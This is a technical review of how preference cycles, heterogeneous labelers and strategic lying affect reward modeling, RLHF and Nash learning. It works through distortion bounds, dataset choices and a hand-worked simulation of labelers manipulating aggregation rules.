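A reward model can't reproduce a cycle, but it may also be unable to see one, because responses with the same features get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart separate the resulting losses exactly. Let p be the share of labelers who prefer one response to another, let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the model, and let q be the model's Bradley-Terry prediction. Then

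excess loss = average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, q).

Excess loss is the model's expected loss minus that of a predictor that knows every p. KL here compares two probabilities instead of two policies. The first average, which Dong, Yu and Poupart call the embedding loss, measures the preference information that the features discard. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the score is from the preference information that the features retain.

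In their example, the three responses in the 2/3 cycle have two yes-or-no features: a is (1, 0), b is (0, 1) and c is (1, 1). If the model sees only the first feature, a and c look identical and p̃ is 1/2 for every pair. The excess loss is then 0.038, all of it embedding loss. If the model sees both features, the embedding loss falls to zero and the agreement cost rises to 0.038. (These figures assume that both responses in a pair are independent draws, so a third of the pairs compare a response with itself.)

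Dong, Yu and Poupart also prove a lower bound on the excess loss:

2e + (ℓ²/2) · P.

Here e is the average squared gap between p and p̃. P is the weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle, as seen through the features, in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ. Each cycle's weight is its smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃), and ℓ is ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). With both features visible and δ at 1/6, the bound is 0.012, about a third of the true loss. (Their version for DPO has 8e instead of 2e. With one feature visible that would be 0.148, far above the actual loss of 0.038, and the inequality they use supports only 2e.)

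If developers add features and keep the old ones, the lowest achievable loss cannot rise, because every earlier reward remains available. In the example, that loss stays at 0.038. Dong, Yu and Poupart conclude that both very poor and very rich features can be worse than intermediate ones, because e falls and a lower bound on P rises as features become richer. That conclusion doesn't follow for the best reward on each set of features. Their theorem covers only rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than p̃, a limit that can tighten as features are added but that ordinary training doesn't impose. Richer features can still do harm in practice if data are scarce or the optimisation is poor.

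#### Jokes, sushi and chatbots

Dong, Yu and Poupart tested their account on synthetic data and three human datasets. In the synthetic data, several types of labeler share a ranking but also have preferences that rotate from type to type, so the cycles are built in. Jester contains ratings of jokes, Sushi contains rankings of kinds of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot conversations. For each number of feature dimensions, the researchers gave one score to each group of responses with identical features and fitted the scores by gradient descent.

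As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. If each set of features includes the previous one, as their theory assumes, an exact fit cannot produce that minimum. Overfitting can't explain it either, because they fitted and evaluated the scores on the same data. One possible cause is that gradient descent stopped before it reached the best fit. The argument does not apply to their DPO runs, which evaluated a fixed policy without refitting it. Labelers who click at random can also make the agreement cost rise, so a rise is not evidence of cycles.

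Jester and Sushi have an advantage over most language model data because many people judged the same small set of items. But both datasets concern only taste. They may be a fair guide to prompts that ask for a joke or a poem, but people often agree almost unanimously on which response to a factual or coding prompt is better. MT-Bench is closer to the labeling that developers do, but it has only about 3,300 human judgments of six models' answers to 80 two-turn questions, or fewer than two per pair of answers. When a pair has only one judgment, the observed share of labelers who prefer either answer is always 0% or 100%, and Dong, Yu and Poupart describe no correction for this noise.

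### Measured cycle rates

Several published cycle rates for comparisons of model responses come from language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three such judges on long answers to questions. Among the triples in which a cycle was possible, GPT-4o's choices formed one 4.7% of the time, Llama-4's 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's 15.3%. Random choices would form a cycle half the time, because after a judge picks a over b and b over c, either choice between a and c is equally likely, and picking c completes the cycle. These rates measure how consistent a single judge is and don't show how often human majorities form cycles. The two kinds of cycle may have a similar cause, though, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one model's choices can mix several coherent rankings, much as a crowd's do.

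*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) includes four sets of 216 to 363 cyclic cases each, but the researchers selected these cases to contain cycles. They looked for three responses where, for example, the first beat the second on honesty and the second beat the third on helpfulness. Such cases can test whether a model can learn a cycle, but they can't be used to estimate how common cycles are.

Data cleaning can also remove cycles before anyone counts them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) says human preferences are often intransitive, yet its pipeline corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles mainly as a sign of unreliable judgments, and its guarantees assume that a true ranking exists. Both approaches make sense if most cycles are errors, but a cycle rate calculated from the cleaned data would be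 too low.

Errors alone can produce many cycles. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. By the formula from the test of linear rewards, labelers who give their usual answer 80% of the time would repeat their choices at this rate. A labeler with a perfectly consistent ranking and a 20% error rate would produce a cycle on 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of triples.

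Majorities of small panels have the same problem. The table compares two populations in which every majority is 60%. The majorities rank a above b above c in one population and form a cycle in the other. The figures assume that answers to different pairs are independent.

| Labelers per pair | Cycle observed if the population has a ranking | Cycle observed if the population has a cycle |
|---|---|---|
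| 1 | 24% | 28% |
| 5 | 22% | 35% |
| 25 | 13% | 61% |
| 101 | 2% | 94% |

With one labeler per pair, as in much preference data, the two populations look almost the same.

### A test that allows for noise

A better test would collect many judgments on a few responses. For each of 40 prompts, researchers could take six responses and have the same 101 people compare all 15 pairs. This would require 60,600 comparisons, or about ten hours per person at one comparison a minute, and would provide 800 triples of responses to check for cycles. Some prompts should have responses that trade accuracy against brevity or warmth, because cycles seem most likely there.

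Researchers should also ignore narrow majorities. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) ignore them when counting a preference model's mistakes, because a reversal on a near-tie may be only noise. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* support this reasoning, since people chose the same side 73.9% of the time after a strong initial preference and 58.6% after a slight one.

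Suppose 60% of the population prefers a to b, 60% prefers b to c, and people split evenly between a and c. The population has no cycle, but a panel of 101 labelers would show one 48% of the time. If researchers count only cycles in which every observed majority is at least 60%, the rate falls below 1%. This threshold also excludes some real cycles. A cycle with majorities of two-thirds in the population would meet it about four times in five, but one with majorities of 60% would meet it only about one time in eight.

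To find out how many false cycles remain, researchers need to simulate a population that has no cycles. For each prompt, they can take each of the 720 possible rankings of the six responses, keep the observed shares that agree with it, and replace the others with 50%. The ranking that makes the actual answers most likely defines the closest population without a cycle. Simulating 101 labelers from this population many times shows how many cycles noise alone produces. If 5% of the real triples passed the threshold and the simulated figure was almost always below 2%, the difference would be good evidence of real cycles.

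This baseline is probably cautious. If the simulation draws each answer independently, evenly split triples form cycles about 25% of the time, compared with about 9% for large panels of people with consistent rankings. Researchers could then retest the triples that pass on a new, larger panel, which is cheap because each triple has only three pairs.

Researchers should also report the smallest share of majority preferences that any ranking must contradict. With six responses, a single cycle may force a reward model to get only one of the 15 pairs wrong. If each labeler's ranking is consistent, the best ranking can contradict just the narrowest majority in the cycle, which is never more than two-thirds of labelers.

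### Learning the pairs directly

Developers can avoid relying on a single score by training a model that takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* gives each response a short vector instead of one number. This lets it represent a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three two-dimensional vectors pointing 120 degrees apart can do this if the log-odds of preference depend on the sine of the angle between them. Such a model doesn't identify a best response when there is a cycle, so developers also need a rule for choosing a policy, such as a maximal lottery or Nash learning.

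A preference model that doesn't assume a ranking needs more data. If a beats b two times in three and b beats c two times in three, a Bradley-Terry reward implies that a beats c four times in five, even if nobody has compared a with c. Without the ranking assumption, the first two results imply nothing about a and c.

With 100 responses of similar quality, about 9,900 comparisons are enough to estimate every pair's share with a standard error of five percentage points under the Bradley-Terry model. Estimating each of the 4,950 pairs separately with the same precision takes 100 comparisons per pair, or 495,000 in total. With six responses, the totals are about 500 under the model and 1,500 for separate estimates.

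Real preference models share information across pairs through their features, which reduces the data they need, but a pairwise model still needs more than a single score does. A linear reward on 768 features has 768 weights. The corresponding pairwise model has one weight for every pair of features, or 294,528 in total, which is more than the number of training comparisons in HH-RLHF. Shorter vectors need fewer weights but can represent fewer patterns of preference.

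Formenti and colleagues point out that the data hardly constrain a preference model's predictions on unfamiliar comparisons, and that tuning a policy against the model can exploit its errors there. They train several preference models and search for pairs on which the models disagree, so that people can label them next. In small experiments with a synthetic judge instead of people, this search found more comparisons on which the models' average prediction reversed a clear preference.

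Whether the extra data are worth collecting depends on g, the amount by which the best single score's expected loss per comparison exceeds that of the true shares. With many responses, separate estimates for each pair start to predict better than the best single score at about 1/(2g) comparisons per pair. If responses beat each other in cycles by 60 to 40 and the best single score rates them all equally, g is 0.02 and the threshold is about 25 comparisons per pair. If cycles are rare and g is 0.001, the threshold is about 500.

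## How much average welfare is lost

Even when majority preferences form a ranking that a single score can reproduce, following it can serve people badly on average. Suppose 60% of labelers value response x at 0.1 and y at 0, while 40% value y at 0.9 and x at 0. Average utility is 0.06 for x and 0.36 for y. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, x still wins 60% of comparisons, because each pick counts equally, however much the labeler cares.

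Comparisons recover some of this information if labelers sometimes pick the response they like less. Suppose labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards equal to βu, where u is the labeler's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply choices follow utility. This β is unrelated to the one that controls how far tuning can move the policy. In this example, more consistent labelers produce a worse outcome. At β = 10, the majority group picks x only 73% of the time and the minority almost always picks y, so y wins 56% of all comparisons. At β = 50, the majority group picks x 99% of the time and x wins 60%. The winner changes from y to x at about β = 16, where the majority group picks x five times in six.

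Smaller losses can occur when choices are noisier. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first type values long summaries at 1, medium ones at 0.25 and short ones at 0. For the second type, the values for long and short are swapped. The third type values medium summaries at 0.25 and the others at 0. With β = 4, medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so the pooled fit ranks them first, but their average utility is 0.25, compared with 0.33 for long or short ones.

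### A loss that no method can avoid

Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, bounds the worst-case distortion over all populations with utilities between 0 and 1, given unlimited comparisons. Distortion can also be calculated for a single population. In the example with x and y, a method that always chooses x has a distortion of 6.

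They prove that if each labeler makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

The worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare attained is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. Adding more labelers does not reduce it.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons contain no information about which response is best. At β = 5, for example, suppose 19.9% of labelers value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80.1% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The small group picks the special response over any other 99.3% of the time and the large group does so 37.8% of the time, which averages to 50% across all labelers. Comparisons between any two of the other responses also split evenly. Because every comparison is even, a method choosing among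 many responses will almost certainly miss the special one. That response has an average utility of 0.199 and the others 0.080, a ratio of 2.48. The ratio rises to 2.53 as the large group's utilities shrink towards zero and the group sizes adjust to keep every comparison even.

Two answers from each labeler could reveal which response is the special one, because a person who picks it once is more likely to pick it again. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any rule that meets one condition: if a response loses to every other by majority vote, the rule chooses it with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. RLHF meets this condition, and so do most rules that social choice theorists recommend.

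### Nash learning and the straight-line proof

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses the share of people who prefer each response to each other response and does not fit a reward. It looks for a policy whose responses people prefer, on average, at least half the time when compared with those of any other permitted policy. When any policy is permitted, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. If one response beats all others, the lottery always chooses it, and in a three-way cycle with equal majorities it chooses each response a third of the time.

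To prove the guarantee, Gölz and colleagues bound the curve that turns utility differences into choice probabilities between two straight lines. For a difference t between 0 and 1, the lead over an even split, σ(βt) − 1/2, bends downwards as t grows (σ is the Bradley-Terry curve). It therefore lies below the line that touches it at zero, which has slope β/4, and above the line that joins its two ends, which has slope s = σ(β) − 1/2. At β = 5 the slopes are 1.25 and 0.49. It follows that for every labeler,

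P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · u(x) − s · u(y).

The right side is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over labelers gives the same expression in average utilities. If x comes from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero on average, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. Hence s times the best welfare is at most β/4 times the Nash policy's welfare, and the distortion is at most (β/4)/s, which equals the lower bound that applies to every method.

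Nash learning does not recover intensity. In the example with x and y at β = 50, it chooses x, just as RLHF does. It has a better guarantee than RLHF when there are more responses or when the policy has to stay close to the starting model.

RLHF without such a limit is equivalent to the Borda count, and Gölz and colleagues use this to prove that its distortion is at least about β when β is large and at most the square of the Nash figure, or 6.4 at β = 5. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) lower the upper bound to twice the Nash figure, or 5.07 at β = 5, and prove the same bound for the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins. These upper bounds do not grow with the number of people or responses, whereas strategyproof rules can cause a k-fold loss among k labelers.

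Alipour and Goyal find that when voters make random errors, Borda and Copeland have lower distortion than plurality, which elects the option with the most first places. Classical results, which assume that voters rank options without error, give the opposite order. Under that assumption, plurality is the best deterministic rule, and there is no finite limit on the distortion of Borda or Copeland. With random errors, plurality's distortion can grow exponentially with β when there are enough options, because similar options divide their supporters. At β = 5 with 150 options, it can exceed 70. A developer who only asks labelers for their favourite among many responses therefore loses a guarantee that pairwise comparisons provide.

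### Why a limit on distance hurts RLHF

Gölz and colleagues replace the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model with a fixed limit on the KL divergence. They prove that any policy that is optimal under the penalty is also optimal under some limit. The benchmark is the best policy within the limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, because the straight-line argument works for any convex set of permitted policies. RLHF's worst case becomes exponential in β.

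An example at β = 10 shows how this can happen. One labeler in 1,000 values b at 1 and the other two responses, a and c, at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Average utility is therefore about 0.1 for a and 0.001 for b. Almost everyone prefers c, so a and b rarely beat it. But b beats c in 0.10% of comparisons, mostly because of its few supporters, while a beats c in only 0.06%, mostly by chance.

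If c appears in the data 2,000 times as often as a or b, these rare wins outweigh the few direct comparisons between a and b, although a wins 73% of those. The fitted reward then ranks c first, b second and a third. Without a limit, this is harmless because RLHF selects c. But suppose the starting model produces a and b about equally often and c almost never. Within a suitable limit, the policy can move freely between a and b but can hardly increase its use of c. RLHF then selects b, which is about 100 times worse than a. Nash learning compares the two directly and selects a.

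As β grows, upsets against c become exponentially rarer, so an exponentially smaller minority can put b ahead of a. If the developer chooses which responses to pair instead of drawing the two independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any β. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits one Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

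The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the starting model produces. In the standard pipeline, the compared responses come from the starting model or something close to it. Oko and colleagues later showed that RLHF's distortion in this case is at most a constant times β if the developers also clip extreme rewards before tuning, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. The table gives worst cases at β = 5.

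| Method | No limit on distance | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per labeler | At least 2.53 | At least 2.53 |
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| RLHF, pairs drawn independently | Between 2.53 and 5.07 | Grows exponentially with β |
| RLHF, clipped rewards, pairs from the starting model | At most a constant times β | At most a constant times β |

The exponential bound is therefore a reason for caution about reusing comparisons from an unrelated source, such as another developer's model, rather than a prediction for every RLHF system.

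### What more answers from each labeler can restore

Choices alone can reveal the ranking by average utility if people differ in a regular way. For example, if their utility differences are spread symmetrically around the average difference, the response with the higher average utility also wins the majority of comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims to recover the ranking this way, and Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that it relies on a symmetry assumption. The utility differences in the example with x and y are far from symmetric.

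Shirali and colleagues ask how much information about labelers would remove the need for such assumptions. Their smallest addition is a record of which two answers came from the same person. These pairs of answers show how much people disagree, and the disagreement allows a correction to the usual fit. If m is the average difference in reward and V is its variance across people, the share who pick x is roughly

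σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V.

Ordinary fitting drops the second term. In the example with x and y at β = 2, the true average difference is −0.6 and x wins 38.7% of comparisons, from which the ordinary fit estimates a difference of −0.46. With V included, the formula predicts 38.6% at the true difference, so the correction recovers that difference almost exactly. But at β = 10, the formula predicts that x wins 54% of comparisons, when the true figure is 44%. The correction works best when people disagree mildly, which is also when the least welfare could be lost.

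At the other extreme, every type of user labels every pair. For this case, Shirali and colleagues give a version of direct preference optimization that learns the policy with the best average reward, using only the pairs on which all types agree. This works because the odds that one labeler picks x over y are exp(r(x) − r(y)). Multiplying these odds over all types gives the odds that they all pick x rather than all pick y, and the exponent becomes the sum of their reward differences.

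Unanimity can be very rare. Suppose five equally common types represent the example with x and y, three with the majority's view and two with the minority's. All five agree on 2% of comparisons at β = 10 and on about one in three million at β = 50. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every loss of this kind that reaches the right policy must ignore the pairs on which types disagree. Developers can use all the data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, but this means training and storing several models.

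Aiyer and Shao study the case where each person answers the same comparison repeatedly. The number of repeats per person must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options, and they give methods that achieve this rate. The simpler method of estimating each person's utility difference within its permitted range and averaging the estimates needs about 1/Δ² repeats. It is biased because it cuts off estimates above the maximum but not those below it.

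One of their better methods uses the fact that, if a person picks x with probability p, the log-odds equal

Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, ...

The chance that x wins all of the first k comparisons is pᵏ, so counting such runs estimates each term. The method stops after a random number of repeats and gives extra weight to the long runs it observes. In one set of simulations it needed between 1 and 2.24 repeats on average, but some people must answer many more times. For a gap of 0.05, the error bound in the proof requires the method to allow up to 14 repeats at β = 1 and about 450 at β = 5. The other methods may need fewer.

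These repeats must be independent, but a person who remembers their first answer will probably give it again. Existing data contain few repeats of any kind. Aiyer and Shao cite a Chatbot Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user on average.

### From the worst case to a real population

Worst-case distortion is a limit over every imaginable population, and a real one may lose almost nothing. Brodkey and colleagues prove a sharper limit for populations that largely agree. Let R be the average utility people would get if each received their own favourite response, minus the average utility of the best single policy. With enough data, Nash learning then loses at most

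((β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)) − 1) · R.

If everyone has the same favourite and the policy is allowed to always choose it, R and the loss are both zero. In the example with x and y, R is 0.42 − 0.36 = 0.06. At β = 5, Nash learning loses at most 0.09 and its distortion is at most 1.34, well below the general limit of 2.53. At β = 50, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.44 on the loss, which is larger than any possible loss.

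To calculate R or the distortion, researchers need to know people's utilities. They can ask for ratings or collect repeated choices, but either way they need a common scale and an estimate of β. Ratings also contain errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labelers' responses reflect stable preferences only to varying degrees, and random errors make the differences between people look larger than they are.

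Choices alone cannot separate β from the utilities, so when β can differ between labelers, we cannot tell whose preferences are stronger. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, interprets a larger β as meaning that a labeler's choices track their rewards more closely. Suppose one labeler picks a over b 73% of the time and another picks b over a 95% of the time, so that their log-odds are about 1 and 3. If both have the same β, the second labeler's preference is three times as strong, and b has the higher average utility. If the second labeler's β is three times as large, the two preferences are equally strong, and a and b have the same average utility.

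Researchers often avoid this problem by setting each person's least-liked response to 0 and their favourite to 1. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so someone who finds all the responses nearly the same counts as much as someone who urgently needs one of them. Using raw ratings instead assumes that a 7 means the same to everyone. Comparison data can't show which assumption is right, so researchers should report results under both.

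Distortion also depends on where the zero point of utility is set. If everyone in the example with x and y valued both responses 0.1 more, their choices and the gap of 0.30 in average utility would stay the same, but the ratio would fall from 6 to 2.9. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums of people's rewards, up to a constant, give a ranking that does not depend on facts that choices don't reveal. Average utility is such a sum, so its ranking does not depend on the zero point. A study should report the gap in average utility as well as the ratio.

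Once a scale is set, β can be calculated from how often people pick a clearly better response. Gölz and colleagues illustrate this by assuming, rather than measuring, that a person picks their least-liked response over their favourite 1% of the time. This gives β = ln 99, or about 4.6, and a distortion of at most 2.34 for Nash learning.

The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allow a rough estimate of β. They are consistent with labelers giving their usual answer 80% of the time, which would make the typical log-odds ln 4, or 1.39. If the typical pair differs by a third of a labeler's range, β is about 4.2, and the limits are about 2.1 for Nash learning and 4.3 for RLHF without a distance constraint. At this β, pooled comparisons would choose y over x in the opening example. But the one-third figure is a guess, and changes in taste between the two sessions would make the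 estimate of β too low.

### Response times and ties

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover average utility from one anonymous choice per labeler and the time it took. It relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology, in which evidence moves randomly but drifts towards the better option at a speed v equal to the difference in utility. The person decides when the evidence reaches a boundary at b or −b. The choice follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2b, and the average decision time is (b/v) · tanh(bv).

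At β = 50, labelers in the opening example who mildly prefer x would take about nine times as long to respond as those who strongly prefer y. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time so that the weighted average of the choices equals the average utility difference, whatever the mix of people. They also show how to estimate b from the same data.

They tested the method on simulated data and on a dataset in which people chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. It did as well as a version that knew the true boundary, while the estimate from choices alone stayed biased even with more data. Payments take a moment to read, but a labeler may need several minutes to read two chatbot responses, so response time would mostly reflect their length and the labeler's reading speed. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for time that people do not spend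 deciding, but standard preference datasets do not record response times.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If boundaries differed, a cautious person who takes longer over every decision would look like someone with weak preferences. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a common β, so response times do not remove the need to assume that people's utilities are comparable.

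Letting labelers report ties would be a simpler way to collect some information about intensity. If people in the opening example called any difference below 0.2 a tie, the 60% who mildly prefer x would report ties and y would win. But a difference of 0.25 would still count as much as one of 0.9. People may also have different thresholds for calling a tie, and a developer could not tell a high threshold from a weak preference.

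### Losses on human and simulated ratings

Some experiments measure how often pooled fitting gets the ranking wrong, but not how much utility is lost. Shirali and colleagues relabeled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B. A model trained on anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the order of average reward. Training on labels on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. For policies trained directly on the comparisons, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers obtained the unanimous labels by resampling the simulated users' answers until all three agreed, which would be expensive with people.

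They also examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each political group's reward for an answer option from the share of the group that chose it. Having some options appear in comparisons more often than others changed the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. The ranking by average reward cannot change in this way. This evidence is limited because it comes from survey options and uses rewards inferred for whole groups.

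Brodkey and colleagues measure distortion directly. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, rescaled them to serve as utilities, and simulated one comparison per person. They then trained policies on data from 90% of the people and calculated welfare from the ratings of the rest. Each policy was a lottery over the coffees, within a KL divergence of 0.5 from equal probabilities. For each method, they report the highest distortion among six overlapping groups, including the whole population and groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. They repeated the experiment using the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table gives averages over many runs.

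| Policy | Coffee, choices follow ratings exactly | Coffee, β = 4 | Simulated ratings, choices follow ratings exactly | Simulated ratings, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| Their method, lottery depends on a person's groups | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Even split, no training | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

When choices follow ratings exactly, β is infinite and the theory gives no limit on distortion, but the worst-off group's distortion under Nash learning was 1.28. The whole population is one of the six groups, so its average distortion was at most 1.28. At β = 4, the theory's limit for the whole population is 2.07. On these ratings, the theoretical worst case is much larger than the actual loss.

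However, little average welfare could be lost in the coffee data. An even split over the four coffees came within 12% of the best lottery for the worst-off group. The KL limit also prevents any policy from serving one coffee more than about 73% of the time, so the permitted policies are all fairly similar. The simulated ratings have a wider range because two of the six answers are factually wrong. But a single model produced all the ratings, and the personas may not disagree as people do.

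Compared with the even split, Nash learning raised average welfare for coffee drinkers as a whole but lowered it for several groups. This is why the even split has the lower figure in the table. The main experiments do not include RLHF, but the ratings are public, so other researchers could calculate the Borda winner's distortion on the same people and compare it with the theory's limit of twice the Nash figure.

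## A simulation that tests incentives and welfare on real labeler data

Brodkey and colleagues measured how much welfare people lose when everyone answers honestly. Researchers again need simulated labelers to measure how much a liar gains and how much everyone else loses from the lie. They would fit a reward to each real person's recorded choices, treat the fitted rewards as true, and calculate how much each simulated person could gain by lying. This requires no new labels, but researchers would need an experiment with people to learn how many would actually lie.

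### Choosing the data

The simulation needs data that record who made each choice. Anthropic's HH-RLHF doesn't qualify, because the published data don't show which of its 115 labelers made each comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the largest candidate, Community Alignment, in which people from five countries picked the best of four responses. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm. *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) asked people to rank countries, films and paintings, and usually also to predict how others would rank them. Wojtowicz and colleagues used a dataset in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney transplant.

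| Dataset | Size | Overlap between people | Form of answer | Known repeats | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people, median of 67 picks each | At least 10 people on each of 2,582 prompts | Best of four responses | None known | Individual rewards, unanimity, majorities |
| PRISM | About 1,500 people, median of 19 comparisons each | One person per prompt | Scores | A few, by chance | Coverage |
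| Habermas Machine | 2,710 elections, five people in each | All five rank the same four statements | Rankings | None known | Linearity of majority rankings |
| PluriHarms | 100 people, 150 ratings each | Everyone rates every prompt | Ratings from 0 to 100 | Seven pairs of similar prompts | Stability |
| MT-Bench | About 3,300 judgments of six models' answers | Fewer than two judgments per pair of answers | Choices | None known | A rough check for cycles |
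| Kidney allocation | 77 people, about 480 choices each | The same five features describe every patient | Choices | 23% of comparisons | Linearity, stability, the incentive bound |
| SP-Rank | 1,152 people, 10 or 12 questions each | About 40 or 16 people per question | Picks or rankings, usually with predictions | None known | What people know about others |

According to the earlier calculation, the incentive bound for the median rule is informative only with at least 25 comparisons per feature. The kidney data easily meet this condition, but the median person in Community Alignment made enough picks for only two features. The kidney data are therefore better for testing the bound, though Community Alignment is closer to the data developers collect.

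PluriHarms and SP-Rank can only supplement other datasets. The PluriHarms ratings are of prompts, so they do not show which response a person would want. SP-Rank's questions have factual answers, such as which country has more people, so its votes are guesses rather than preferences.

### From recorded choices to a vote

The simulation has six steps.

1. Fit weights θ_i to each labeler's answers by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss plus |θ_i − θ̄|²/(2τ²). Here θ̄ is the average of all labelers' weights, and a smaller τ pulls each person closer to it. Held-out comparisons determine τ.
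2. Draw each simulated labeler's true weights from the range of values that the fit leaves plausible.
3. Collect a pool of responses to each prompt and compute their features.
4. Simulate honest answers and find the winner under pooled Bradley-Terry fitting, summed individual rewards, max-min, the pessimistic median and a randomly chosen labeler.
5. Search for the false weights that most benefit each labeler under each rule.
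6. Record the labeler's gain, the change in average welfare and the theoretical bound.

The second step corrects a bias in the first. Suppose people's true weights on a feature and the estimation error each have a variance of 1. The raw estimates then have a variance of 2, so people appear to disagree more than they do. Shrinking the estimates towards the average lowers the variance to 0.5, so they appear to disagree too little. Random draws from the remaining uncertainty bring the variance back to 1.

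Researchers should also check that personal weights predict held-out choices better than one shared set of weights. Eldagla and colleagues found no such improvement on Community Alignment with features from a reward model. If the simulation's features also give no improvement, the conflicts between simulated labelers may be mostly estimation error.

The pool must contain responses that differ in ways people care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that ordinary sampling from language models produces responses too similar to reveal many disagreements over values. Labelers could gain little by lying about their preferences in such a pool, so every rule would look safe from manipulation. For Community Alignment, the researchers instead prompted a model to write three deliberately different responses and added one ordinary response.

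### A case worked by hand

One way to check the code is to run it on a small case in which three labelers judge three responses. Each rule must select one response, and there are enough comparisons to make estimation error negligible.

| | a, features (1, 0) | b, features (0, 1) | c, features (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, weights (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Labeler 2, weights (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
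| Labeler 3, weights (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.10 |

If everyone is honest, c has the highest average reward and is also best for the worst-off labeler. It wins under pooled fitting too, because it wins 54% of its comparisons, against 51% for a and 45% for b. With the median weights, (1, 0.5), a wins instead.

Now suppose labeler 1 answers as if their weights were (1.2, −1.6), a vector of the same length as their true weights. The average reported reward becomes 0.73 for a and 0.62 for c. Under max-min, c appears to be worth −0.24 to labeler 1, while a appears to be worth at least 0 to everyone. Under pooled fitting, a wins 54% of its comparisons and c wins 52%. All three rules therefore switch to a.

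| Rule | Winner if all are honest | Average reward | Labeler 1's gain from lying | Average reward after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | c | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Summed rewards | c | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Max-min | c | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Median | a | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Random labeler | a (2/3) or b (1/3) | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |

No labeler can gain by lying under the median rule. Labelers 1 and 3 already get their favourite. Labeler 2 can move the first median weight only between 1 and 2 and the second only between 0 and 0.5. Response a wins everywhere in that range. The theorem doesn't guarantee that lying is useless here, because the three responses do not fill a box.

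But the median rule's protection against lying does not help the group here, because the rule chooses *a* from the start, the same outcome labeler 1 has to lie to get under the other rules. A study that compared the rules only with honest labelers would make the median rule appear to lower welfare, and one that reported only the gains from lying would make it look better than it is. The fairest comparison is average welfare after the labelers have lied whenever lying benefits them.

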